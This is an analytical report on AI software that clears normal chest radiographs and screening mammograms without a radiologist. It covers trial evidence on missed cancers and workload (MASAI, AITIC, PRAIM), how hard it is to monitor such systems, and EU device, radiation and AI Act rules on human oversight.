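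ChestLink's sensitivity for abnormal radiographs was 99.1%, compared with 72.3% for the hospitals' reports. This difference is weak evidence that ChestLink reads radiographs better than radiologists do, because it flagged more than nine in ten of the radiographs, and flagging all of them would have given a sensitivity of 100%. Radiologists also deliberately leave many trivial findings out of their reports. For the 617 radiographs with critical findings, the sensitivities were much closer, at 99.8% for ChestLink and 93.5% for the hospitals' reports.

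The same group then tested how many more radiographs an AI could report automatically if it ignored trivial findings. *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024) covered 1,961 patients from four Danish hospitals and used a different commercial product. Two chest radiologists labelled 1,231 of the radiographs "remarkable" and 730 "unremarkable", meaning they showed nothing clinically important.

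The product can score up to 124 findings. Its developer considers 39 of them unremarkable, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* For the study, the developer put the scores for the other 85 findings on a common scale and used the highest as the score for the whole radiograph. The table shows the results at three thresholds, with the number of misses calculated from the sensitivity.

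| Sensitivity | Unremarkable radiographs cleared | Remarkable radiographs cleared | Share of all radiographs cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 (24.5%) | About 1 | 9% |
| 99.0% | 344 (47.1%) | About 12 | 18% |
| 98.0% | 385 (52.7%) | About 25 | 21% |

Lowering the AI's sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% clears 165 more unremarkable radiographs and about 11 more remarkable ones. Lowering it again to 98.0% isn't worthwhile, because it clears only 41 more unremarkable radiographs and about 12 more remarkable ones, so nearly a quarter of the additional patients have something worth reporting. One of them was a 67-year-old woman whose tumour looked like a pleural plaque, a harmless thickening of the lining of the lung. Her radiologist had spotted it and referred her for a CT scan. The AI flagged her radiograph at the two higher sensitivities but cleared it at 98.0%.

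The researchers also compared how serious the misses were. They set the AI to the same sensitivity as the hospitals' reports, 87.2%, so that each missed 158 remarkable radiographs. A chest radiologist graded the misses without knowing whether the AI or the hospital report had made them. He called a miss critical if he would have phoned the referring doctor at once, checked whether the doctor already knew, or asked for follow-up imaging in the report. The AI had 27 critical misses and the reports had 14, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The reports had more misses that would have led to no action, with 100 compared with the AI's 80.

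In RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), Louis Plesner, who led the study, suggests that radiologists make fewer serious mistakes because they know the patient's clinical situation. An AI must therefore be more sensitive than a radiologist to be equally safe. In this study, the AI needed 95.4% sensitivity to have no more critical misses than the reports. All three thresholds in the table meet that standard, but the researchers chose them using the test radiographs.

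### Larger tests of ChestLink

A study at University Hospital Birmingham compared ChestLink with 82,761 existing reports. According to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, clinicians had reported 37,048 of the radiographs as normal, and ChestLink cleared 9,821 of these (26.5%). It also cleared 426 that clinicians had reported as abnormal. Fifteen of those disagreements were clinically significant, or about one per 680 cleared radiographs. This rate is lower than in the silent trial, but the two studies may have defined "significant" differently.

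In *Dr. Aditya Kale*, an interview with the manufacturer, Oxipit, Aditya Kale, who led the work, gave figures for a full year of radiographs. ChestLink issued normal reports on just under 15,000 of them, and its disagreements with the original reports fell from 4% to 1% after a consultant radiologist reviewed them. If that means 1% of the cleared radiographs, about 150 had some abnormality. Kale, Vadera and colleagues (2025) published the validation in a journal supplement. Despite the results, Kale said that moving straight to full use might be going too far and that he would first want ChestLink to run in the background for a while.

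Researchers in Oulu, Finland, tested ChestLink on 9,579 radiographs from primary care. *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* (2022) reports that it correctly cleared 1,692 of them and missed noncritical findings in nine others. Four of the nine showed a slightly enlarged heart, four showed lungs slightly more opaque than normal, and one showed a little fluid around a lung.

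### Why "normal" is hard to define

In Oulu, 4,451 radiographs were normal according to the original reports, and 4,644 according to a consensus reading. Readers can disagree because "normal" has no standard definition, as Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. A radiologist may reasonably treat an old scar or a healed rib fracture as normal in an elderly patient with a long history of lung disease, even though it departs from a textbook chest.

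A system that sends every radiograph with a scar to a radiologist will clear few, especially among older patients. Ignoring scars lets it clear more, but it then has to distinguish old scars from new tumours. ChestLink, as tested in Denmark, did not process earlier radiographs, so it had to assess each spot by appearance alone, which can go wrong, as the tumour that resembled a pleural plaque shows.

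Medical devices raise a similar problem, because a correctly placed catheter needs no comment but one in the wrong vein may need urgent attention. In the second Danish study, a 64-year-old man had a catheter that might have entered the azygos vein, a side branch in the chest. The hospital reported the radiograph as unremarkable, and the AI flagged it only at the two stricter thresholds. On radiographs taken after an operation, the system must also distinguish expected changes from complications.

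Developers design most chest AI products to detect specific abnormalities, such as pneumonia or lung nodules, according to *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*. If such a product finds none of them, the patient may still have another disease. Even a product that scores 124 findings will detect a disease not among them only if the disease happens to raise the score for one of those findings.

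A report should also answer the referring doctor's question. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the radiograph is normal. A radiologist who has read the request can recommend one, but an AI given only the image lacks the information to do so. A hospital could reduce this risk by never letting the AI clear patients with certain symptoms, though it would then clear fewer radiographs.

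The definition of "normal" affects how much work an AI can take over. In the first Danish study, 28% of radiographs were completely normal, while 37% were unremarkable in the second. The studies also had different exclusion criteria, so the definition may not account for the whole difference.

### Why the share cleared depends on the setting

The share of radiographs that an AI correctly clears is the share that are normal multiplied by the AI's specificity. The table shows both factors for the published studies. The share of normal radiographs in the silent trial is calculated from its other results.

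| Study | Product | Radiographs that were normal | Normal radiographs cleared | All radiographs correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues, Danish hospitals | ChestLink | 28% | 28% | 8% |
| Birmingham, all sources | ChestLink | 45% | 27% | 12% |
| Oulu, primary care | ChestLink | 48% | 36% | 18% |
| Storey and colleagues, NHS hospitals | Annalise | 53% | 35% | 19% |

Hospitals with many sick patients have fewer normal radiographs to clear, but the proportion of normal radiographs can be far higher elsewhere. Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, found that 458 of 522 radiographs (88%) requested by family doctors and outpatient clinics at one English NHS trust were normal. ChestLink would clear about 32% of them if it had the same specificity as in Oulu.

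Specificity also varies with the patients. Oxipit's *Embracing AI for efficient chest X-ray reporting and quality assurance* states that ChestLink reports about 80% of radiographs from occupational health checks at Šeškinė, a large public clinic in Lithuania. It must therefore clear at least about 80% of the normal ones, more than twice the share in any study in the table. Healthy people of working age have fewer scars and less spinal wear, which probably explains part of the difference. A looser threshold could explain the rest, but Oxipit gives neither the threshold nor the number of abnormal radiographs missed.

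These percentages also leave out radiographs that the AI is not designed to read. In Birmingham, Kale's team collected nearly 200,000 radiographs from one year, but only 140,000 were within ChestLink's scope. He put the reduction in workload at 10.5% of those 140,000, which is about 7.5% of all the chest radiographs. The first Danish study likewise included only posteroanterior radiographs, for which the patient usually stands facing the detector. This excluded the radiographs of very ill patients who could not stand and were X-rayed in bed from the front.

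Oxipit advertises that ChestLink may automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting. Of the three published ChestLink results in the table, only the one from Oulu falls within that range.

### Where radiographs go without a reader

The best-documented live use is in Lithuania, but the documents come from the manufacturer, Oxipit. Its *ChestLink benefits in preventive health check automation* describes an occupational health centre in Kaunas that checks people before they start a job and issues health certificates. If ChestLink finds the radiograph normal, the patient can leave without waiting for a report. The polyclinic that runs the centre takes 110,000 chest radiographs a year, and Oxipit calculated that ChestLink could report 26% of them, or about 29,000. That estimate covers the whole polyclinic, and Oxipit does not say how many radiographs ChestLink clears at the centre.

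At Šeškinė, the examining doctor can also act on ChestLink's result immediately. But the clinic's payment rules still require a radiologist to sign every report, so radiologists may still look at the radiographs, though it is unclear how closely.

Neither account describes an audit of the cleared radiographs. Both clinics also use a second Oxipit product, which compares radiologists' reports with the AI's findings and alerts them to possible omissions. At Šeškinė it typically sends one alert every 30 to 60 days. This product checks the radiologists' work, and it would be a poor check on ChestLink if both products miss the same abnormalities.

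A missed abnormality could do particular harm in this setting. A patient who sees a doctor about a cough will probably return if it persists. Someone who needed a certificate for a driving licence has no symptoms to bring them back, and may not have another chest radiograph for years.

Elsewhere, hospitals mostly still have doctors check every radiograph. Oxipit's *Transforming radiology workflows* reports that Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands tested ChestLink on about 20,000 radiographs and found that it could clear 15–20% of them. The hospital still has a doctor validate each result, which it believes the law requires. Oxipit (2025) announced a pilot at Norway's Vestre Viken hospital trust in which ChestLink drafts normal reports and radiologists review them. The trust says it aims to drop the review once it has documented that this is safe.

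Two NHS trusts in England, one in Somerset and the other in Calderdale and Huddersfield, adopted the product red dot in 2022 and 2023 to identify normal chest radiographs. Staff there probably still read all of these radiographs because, according to Nash and colleagues, British radiation rules require a human to sign off every report.

Business announcements suggest wider use but do not confirm it. The law firm Sorainen reported in 2025 that the diagnostics company Unilabs would use Oxipit's products throughout its European network, but did not say that any radiographs would go unread. When the Swedish company Sectra (2026) agreed to buy Oxipit, it said hospitals in several markets were using the products, but did not name the hospitals or give volumes. There are no published figures on missed disease from a site where radiographs go unread.

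To get such figures, a hospital could have radiologists report a random sample of the cleared radiographs, as Nash and colleagues propose. They expect incident reports alone to be too rare to reveal a problem. The sample would have to be large. At the silent trial's rate of significant misses, a hospital that reread 300 cleared radiographs would find none almost half the time.

The time saved per significant miss depends on how long a normal radiograph takes to report. Leiden's radiologists and trainees spent three to four minutes on each chest radiograph. At that speed, the 12,422 radiographs cleared in the silent trial would take 620 to 830 hours to report, or 20 to 27 hours per significant miss. In a reader study described in Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports*, radiologists averaged 34 seconds. At that speed, the saving would be less than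 four hours per significant miss.

### Reports written by AI

The systems above issue a standard normal report or none, whereas newer models that draft whole reports also cover abnormal radiographs. ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) summarizes a test of such reports on radiographs of 1,539 people from an intensive care unit, an emergency department, health check-ups and a public collection of outpatient images. Seven chest radiologists judged whether each report was acceptable. The table compares the AI's reports with radiologists' reports in the three settings outside intensive care, though the AI's two acceptability figures may also include intensive care patients.

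| | AI-written reports | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable with at most minor revision | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| Acceptable without revision | 66.8% | 75.7% |
| Sensitivity for abnormalities needing referral | 81.2% | 59.4% |
| Specificity | 81.0% | 93.6% |

One of the AI's better reports was for a 68-year-old woman with sudden breathlessness. It described her enlarged heart and fluid around her lungs and suggested a diagnosis. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*, all seven radiologists accepted it without changes.

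Autonomous use requires the stricter standard of acceptability, because nobody would be there to make even minor revisions. A third of the AI's reports and a quarter of the radiologists' own did not meet that standard. Most of the radiologists surveyed said the AI's reports were not yet reliable enough to replace theirs.

The AI's sensitivity of 81% is far below the 97% to 99.9% of the systems that clear normal radiographs. Those systems are more sensitive because they send every doubtful case to a radiologist, whereas a model that writes every report has to report those cases too. A hospital should therefore not treat a normal report from such a model as equivalent to clearance by a system like ChestLink. In RSNA's *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-Ray*, Plesner similarly considers AI effective at identifying normal radiographs but says it should not make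 diagnoses autonomously.

Draft reports written by AI may save radiologists more time than autonomous reporting does, even though a radiologist still reads every radiograph. In the study described by Health Imaging, five radiologists interpreted 758 chest radiographs with and without a draft. The drafts cut the average reading time by 42%, from 34.2 seconds to 19.8. An AI that reported 20% of radiographs on its own would probably save less than 20% of reading time, because normal radiographs tend to be the quickest to read.

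## Clearing normal mammograms without a radiologist

Most European screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, so they can hand the reading over to AI in stages. AI can replace one of the two radiologists, as in one arrangement tested in the ScreenTrustCAD trial. It can also select the mammograms that need only one radiologist, or clear the lowest-scoring ones with no radiologist.

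Double reading takes 200 readings for every 100 women. AI can remove at most half of those readings if a radiologist still looks at every mammogram, so saving more means leaving some mammograms unread by a radiologist. A large randomised trial supports having one radiologist instead of two read mammograms that AI scores as low-risk. No published trial seems to have left mammograms unread, so the evidence for doing so comes from studies in which radiologists still read the mammograms that AI would have cleared.

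### One radiologist for low scores

In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, a product called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

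According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, this cut the number of readings by 44.2%, which implies that about 12% of the mammograms had two readers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues then counted the cancers that appeared in the two years after screening (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The table combines the two sources.

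| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers at stage T2 or above (mostly over 2 cm) | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12% fall in interval cancers could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the trial only just ruled out a 20% rise, as its standard required. The trial is still good evidence that single reading of low-scoring mammograms does not make screening much worse.

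The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it probably overstates the benefit. The published figures imply that radiologists found about 76 more cancers with AI, whereas Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93). Many of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screen, and some might never have caused harm.

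The Capital Region of Denmark has used AI to choose between single and double reading since November 2021, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*. De Vries and colleagues report that the region now finds one more cancer per 1,000 women, with 20.5% fewer recalls and 33.5% less reading. Their analysis was retrospective, so other changes over the same period may have contributed. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have also started using AI-supported reading.

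A software update can change which mammograms get a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested two versions of Transpara on Norwegian mammograms. The version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer one gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the update would cut the share of these cancers that depend on a single radiologist from 12.9% to 6.5%. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers.

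### The British trial

A much larger British trial, EDITH, will compare two uses of AI with double reading. The Department of Health and Social Care's *World leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* (2025) puts planned enrolment at nearly 700,000 women, while the official trial page, the University of Warwick's *EDITH*, puts it at 660,000, at 30 screening centres. Recruitment had begun by early December 2026, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

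The registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), sets out the design. Each centre receives one AI product at random, and each clinic day falls at random into one of three groups:

- Two people read each mammogram without AI.
- One person reads each mammogram, and the AI acts as the second reader.
- The AI reads first. One person then reads the mammograms with a low score and two read those with a high score, all of them knowing the AI's result. Very high scores always go to arbitration.

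EDITH will not test autonomous reporting, because at least one person looks at every mammogram in all three groups. Two people will read mammograms that are unsuitable for the AI, such as those of women with breast implants, but the researchers will still count each woman in the group to which she was assigned. The results will therefore show what happens when a programme adopts AI for everyone, including women whose mammograms it cannot read.

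The researchers will treat finding one extra cancer per 1,000 women as a worthwhile gain and accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000. They will do their first analysis before they have counted interval cancers. The last women are due to join in November 2028 and need more than three years of follow-up, so complete interval cancer results cannot be available before late 2031. Those results should be far more precise than MASAI's, because each group would have about 660 interval cancers at England's usual rate of about 3 per 1,000 women.

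In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists called EDITH's start positive but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

### No radiologist for low scores

In the 2019 paper *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated letting AI clear mammograms without a radiologist. They used 2,652 mammograms from earlier reader studies, including 653 that showed cancer. If the AI had cleared every mammogram it scored 5 or below, radiologists would have had 47% fewer to read, but the AI would also have cleared 7% of the cancers. Clearing only those scored 1 or 2 would have reduced the reading by 17% and missed 1% of the cancers.

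The closest prospective test is AITIC, a Spanish trial of 31,301 women screened in Córdoba between March 2022 and January 2024. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes the two strategies the trial compared. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the AI strategy, Transpara classed examinations with scores of 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with its help.

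According to the AITIC trial's registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah (2021), the researchers would apply both strategies to every woman. Two radiologists therefore read all the examinations that the AI cleared, and their readings show which cancers the AI strategy would have missed.

| | Double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
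| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers that the other strategy missed | 24 | 54 |

The AI cleared 19,917 examinations (63.6%). Eleven of them contained cancers that the standard strategy found, or about one per 1,800 examinations cleared. The AI strategy missed another 13 cancers in examinations that radiologists read. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), a statement by Transpara's maker, compares 11 cancers missed with AI to 54 missed without it, but the like-for-like comparison is 24 to 54 because the 11 excludes those 13 cancers.

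As with decision referral, all of the gain came from the AI helping radiologists with high-scoring examinations. If radiologists had also read the cleared examinations and spotted the same 11 cancers, the total would have been 239 cancers instead of 228. A programme deciding whether to leave examinations unread should compare those two totals, because it can give radiologists the AI's help without letting the AI clear any examinations.

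Nine of the 11 missed cancers were in tomosynthesis examinations. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, gives the share of each type of examination that was cleared, which implies one missed cancer per 1,000 tomosynthesis examinations cleared and one per 5,400 ordinary mammograms. The counts are small, but chance alone would not often produce a difference this large. The AI may be worse at clearing tomosynthesis, or radiologists may find more of the faint cancers on it. Apparently, only one of the two radiologists had noticed the cancer in ten of the 11 cases.

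The rise in recalls was a clear drawback. Recalls increased by 14.8%, or about 220 women, although the researchers had decided in advance to accept a relative increase of no more than 5%. Allegretto reports that the recall rate met the trial's standard, but that cannot be right given the 5% limit. Almost all the extra recalls and extra cancers came from ordinary mammography.

AITIC cannot compare interval cancers between the two strategies, because a cancer could go undetected only if both missed it. It also took place at one screening unit, using mammography machines from one manufacturer.

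### PRAIM: tagged as normal but still read

The largest body of evidence on AI-cleared mammograms comes from PRAIM, a German study published as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. It covered 463,094 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023, of whom the researchers analysed 461,818. The software, made by the Berlin company Vara, used the decision referral design of Leibig and colleagues. It tagged the least suspicious mammograms as normal and warned radiologists if they were about to clear one of the most suspicious. Radiologists still read every mammogram, including those tagged normal.

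The 119 radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI-supported viewer. A woman was in the AI group if at least one of her two readers used it. Some radiologists used the viewer for the mammograms tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because that software had better tools for examining suspicious areas. As a result, the group without AI had a larger share of suspicious mammograms.

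The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to radiologists who read similar mammograms with and without AI. After the correction, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other group, compared with 6.4 and 6.0 before it. Recall rates changed more. The rate with AI was clearly higher than without it before the correction (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000) but slightly lower afterward (37.4 against 38.3), so the finding that AI did not increase recalls depends heavily on the statistical model.

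About 60% of the extra cancers (one per 1,000 women) were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells are still confined to a milk duct. Some of these would never become dangerous, so finding them can lead to unnecessary treatment. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

Most of the improvement probably came from the warnings, as in the earlier simulation. The software showed 2,233 warnings, and radiologists accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were for women who had cancer.

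The AI tagged 262,055 mammograms (56.7%) as normal. Radiologists who read them found 45 cancers, or one per 5,800 mammograms. They also recalled 3,067 women, or 68 for each cancer found, compared with about seven recalls per cancer in the whole study. Letting the AI report these mammograms alone would save reading time and spare about 3,000 healthy women a recall.

Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a mammogram tagged as normal. At that speed, reading each one twice would take about 5,700 hours, or 126 hours per cancer. The average may include interruptions, since the median was 16 seconds. In AITIC, the same average would give 39 hours per cancer.

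The table compares how much reading automatic clearing would save in each study with the cancers it would miss. The Norwegian figures come from a retrospective study of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations, which Yao and Chae (2026) describe in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*.

| Study | Reading saved | Cancers lost |
|---|---|---|
| *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, scores up to 5 | 47% | 7% |
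| AITIC, Spain | 64% | 5.6% |
| Norway, tomosynthesis | About 70% | 2.7% |
| PRAIM, Germany | 57% | 1.6% |

PRAIM's figure is the lowest, but the tag may have lowered it by making radiologists search less carefully. They found one cancer per 7,700 mammograms tagged as normal in the AI group and one per 4,300 in the other group. Chance or the radiologists' choice of viewer could also explain the difference, but the second figure is the safer estimate of how many cancers a programme would miss if it gave up ordinary double reading of these mammograms.

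The researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal. The AI group's cancer detection rate would still have been about 6.7 per 1,000 women, and its recall rate would have fallen to 32.6 per 1,000. Counting interval cancers would not change the comparison much, since the radiologists had missed those too. A bigger uncertainty is whether radiologists would read the remaining mammograms the same way if they no longer saw the easy ones.

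### Vara's autonomous triage

In September 2026, Vara announced that it had received a CE mark for the use that PRAIM only simulated, which is reporting screening examinations as normal without a radiologist. Its announcement, VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026), calls the product the first breast AI certified anywhere for this use. The AI may report examinations that it classes as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist must read all others. According to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, the product is for organised screening only, so it may not clear women who have symptoms.

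Vara cites PRAIM as an important part of its evidence, but The Next Web points out that the study tested AI-supported double reading. PRAIM did not examine what happens to women, radiologists or a screening site when no radiologist reads low-scoring mammograms.

The AI works under a monitoring system called ATMON, short for Autonomous-Triage Monitoring. It has three jobs:

1. It sets the threshold for each site, which matters because scores vary between makes of machine.
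2. It watches for changes in the mammography equipment, the software's operation and daily performance signals. The Next Web adds that it also tracks cancer detection and recall rates.
3. It returns the site to full reading by radiologists if any of these move outside set limits.

The AITIC researchers recommend something similar. In Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, they call for automated image-quality checks and continuous monitoring of the AI before any programme leaves examinations unread. ScreenPoint states that Transpara, the product the researchers tested, is not certified for such use.

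Vara's announcement does not give the share of mammograms that the AI will clear, the expected number of missed cancers or the limits that trigger a return to full reading. In PRAIM, the company set its thresholds to tag about 60% of mammograms as normal, but the autonomous version may use a stricter setting. The announcement does not name any programme that has adopted the product. Vara leaves the decision to adopt it to national guidelines, and The Next Web reports that the company does not expect anyone to switch immediately.

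### What monitoring cannot see

A monitoring system can quickly detect a jump in the share of mammograms that the AI clears. A rise in missed cancers is much harder to detect, because nobody finds a cancer in an unread mammogram until the woman develops symptoms or attends her next screen. In a programme that screens every two years, that can take two years or more, and it will take longer still if the AI gives the cancer a low score again at the next screen.

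The cancer detection rate gives an earlier but very faint signal. Suppose a site screens 24,000 women a year, about the average for a PRAIM site, and finds 150 cancers. If a fault then raises the share of detectable cancers that the AI clears from 3% to 10%, the site will find about 11 fewer cancers a year. But the number found varies by about 12 from year to year by chance. A standard statistical test would need nearly eight years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

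Counting interval cancers would not reveal the fault much better. At the rate in MASAI's double-reading group, the site would have about 42 interval cancers after each year's screening. If four in ten of the extra missed cancers caused symptoms before the next screen, the total would rise to about 46, which is well within normal variation.

Pooling results from many sites would help detect a fault that affected all of them, as a bad software update might. Vara says it handles more than 250,000 screenings a month. If a fault of this size affected that many women, the fall in detection would be clear within a few months. Pooling would do little to reveal a fault in one site's equipment.

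Even a confirmed interval cancer does not show that the AI made a mistake, since most of those that Subelack and colleagues reviewed were invisible on the earlier mammogram. To check, a programme would have to ask radiologists to re-examine the unread mammogram of each woman with an interval cancer, preferably mixed with mammograms from healthy women so that the radiologists did not know who had developed cancer. It would also need to know how many interval cancers occur in women whose mammograms the AI scores low when radiologists do read them. PRAIM's planned follow-up of two to three years could provide that figure for German women.

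An audit of a random sample would give an answer sooner, but at PRAIM's overall rate, a sample of 3,000 cleared mammograms would have about a 60% chance of containing no cancer that radiologists could find.

Returning a site to full reading also requires enough radiologists. If the AI had been clearing 57% of mammograms and two radiologists had been reading the rest, the number of readings would immediately more than double. A site that had reduced its staff after adopting the AI might not cope. The switch would protect only women screened from then on, and Vara did not say in its announcement whether radiologists would go back and read the mammograms the AI had already cleared.

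## Approval in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States

ChestLink and Vara's software are both certified in Europe to report normal images without a radiologist reading them. Certification lets the maker sell the product for that use, but whether a hospital may use it that way also depends on radiation law and screening guidelines, which often call for a human reader. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not appear to have authorised any radiology AI to report without a physician.

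### What a maker must show in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, covers software that its maker intends for diagnosis. The maker first states the product's intended purpose, including which images it analyses, which patients it is for and who will use it. The maker then has to show that the product is safe and effective for that purpose, but not for any other.

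The purpose also determines whether the product's risk class is I (the lowest), IIa, IIb or III. Rule 11 of the Regulation classifies diagnostic software by the harm that a decision based on its output could cause.

| Possible harm | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or an irreversible decline in health | III |
| A serious decline in health, or surgery | IIb |
| Anything less | IIa |

ChestLink and Vara's software are both in Class IIb, although there is a case for Class III because a missed cancer can be fatal. Guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group reserves Class III for software that itself diagnoses or treats patients in a critical situation, and a woman attending routine screening is probably not in one.

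Greater independence does not necessarily put an AI in a higher risk class. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara granted CE mark for AI breast imaging software*, Vara's previous certificate covered use as an independent second reader and as decision support. The Next Web reports that Vara's earlier certificates were also Class IIb.

Makers of Class III devices must publish a summary of each device's safety and clinical performance, but makers of Class IIb software do not have to. Vara therefore had no duty to publish how many cancers it expects its AI to miss.

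The maker of any device above class I needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. The notified body audits how the company develops and monitors its software, then examines the technical file and the clinical evidence. For a diagnostic AI, that evidence must show that the output relates to a real medical condition, that the software produces this output reliably, and that the results are accurate in the intended patients.

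The Regulation does not set a minimum sensitivity or require a randomised trial. A notified body can accept retrospective studies, or a study of a somewhat different use, if it judges that they support the intended purpose. PRAIM, in which radiologists read every mammogram, could therefore form part of the evidence for an AI that clears mammograms alone. Vara has not named its notified body, according to The Next Web, but the four-digit number beside a product's CE mark identifies the body.

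A certificate lasts for up to five years, during which the maker must collect data on how the product performs in use and, for Class IIb, update a safety report every year. The maker must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, or 10 days if a patient has died. It must also report a significant rise in less serious incidents. But a wrongly cleared mammogram may not be recognised as an incident for years, because someone must first connect it with a later cancer.

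### What the two certificates cover

Oxipit announced ChestLink's certificate in March 2022. Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* describes ChestLink as the first approved imaging AI to make diagnoses autonomously. The FDA had authorised an autonomous AI for retinal photographs in 2018, so the claim is true only if those do not count as medical imaging.

The announcement caused some confusion. According to *Autonomous Radiology AI*, a blog post by the consultancy Hardian Health, Oxipit first published a certificate for its quality management system instead of the product's declaration of conformity, in which a maker states that its device meets the law. The post's author later saw the declaration and found it correct, but would prefer to call the product partly autonomous because it reports only normal radiographs. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical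 imaging?* says the certificate describes ChestLink as a "standalone computer assisted diagnostic medical device for chest X-ray analysis".

Vara's certificate, announced on 2 September 2026, covers only organised breast screening. A hospital that used the software to clear women who had found a lump would be using it outside its intended purpose, and neither the evidence nor the certificate would apply.

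In a statement issued through Business Wire, the company says it could not have obtained the certificate without ATMON, its monitoring system. It says ATMON can also monitor sites that use the AI as decision support or as a second reader. A programme could therefore collect data on its own machines and patients for years before deciding whether to leave any mammograms unread by a radiologist.

### Why a certified product may still need a human reader

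A CE mark lets a manufacturer sell a device on the European market, but hospitals do not have to buy it or use all its functions. The Medical Device Regulation lets each country decide how to organise its health care, including who may use a device. The Next Web reports that some of Vara's customers work under national guidelines that bar autonomous triage.

Radiation law is a further obstacle. Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom requires every medical use of X-rays to take place under the clinical responsibility of a practitioner. Software cannot be a practitioner, because the term means a doctor, dentist or other health professional entitled by national law to take that responsibility. The practitioner's responsibility includes the clinical evaluation of the outcome, which for a radiograph means interpreting the image.

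However, the Directive does not expressly require a practitioner to look at every image. A country could accept that a radiologist takes responsibility for an AI's reports by approving its threshold and checking a sample of its work, or it could insist that a person evaluate each image. Practice differs accordingly. In Leiden, a doctor validates each ChestLink result, while the health centre in Kaunas does not wait for a doctor's validation. The Directive covers only ionising radiation, so it does not affect AI that reads MRI or ultrasound.

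The German directive on early cancer detection, which applied to the PRAIM sites, requires two doctors to read each screening mammogram independently. A German site therefore could not let AI from Vara, a Berlin company, clear mammograms alone, even though the software has European approval. Payment rules can have a similar effect. At the Šeškinė clinic in Lithuania, they require a radiologist to sign every report.

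Professional bodies have less power than legislators, but programmes tend to follow their advice. The European Society of Breast Imaging still endorses AI only as an aid to a radiologist. The new certificate may prompt guideline committees to take a position, since they had no certified product to approve or reject until September 2026.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes any AI medical device that needs a notified body's approval as high-risk, which adds duties for its maker. Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand its limits, watch for signs of malfunction, guard against automation bias, disregard its output and stop it.

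Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to check every result. Human oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The Act requires two people to confirm a result separately only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. It has no such rule for medical devices, which suggests that a well-supervised AI could report some images alone.

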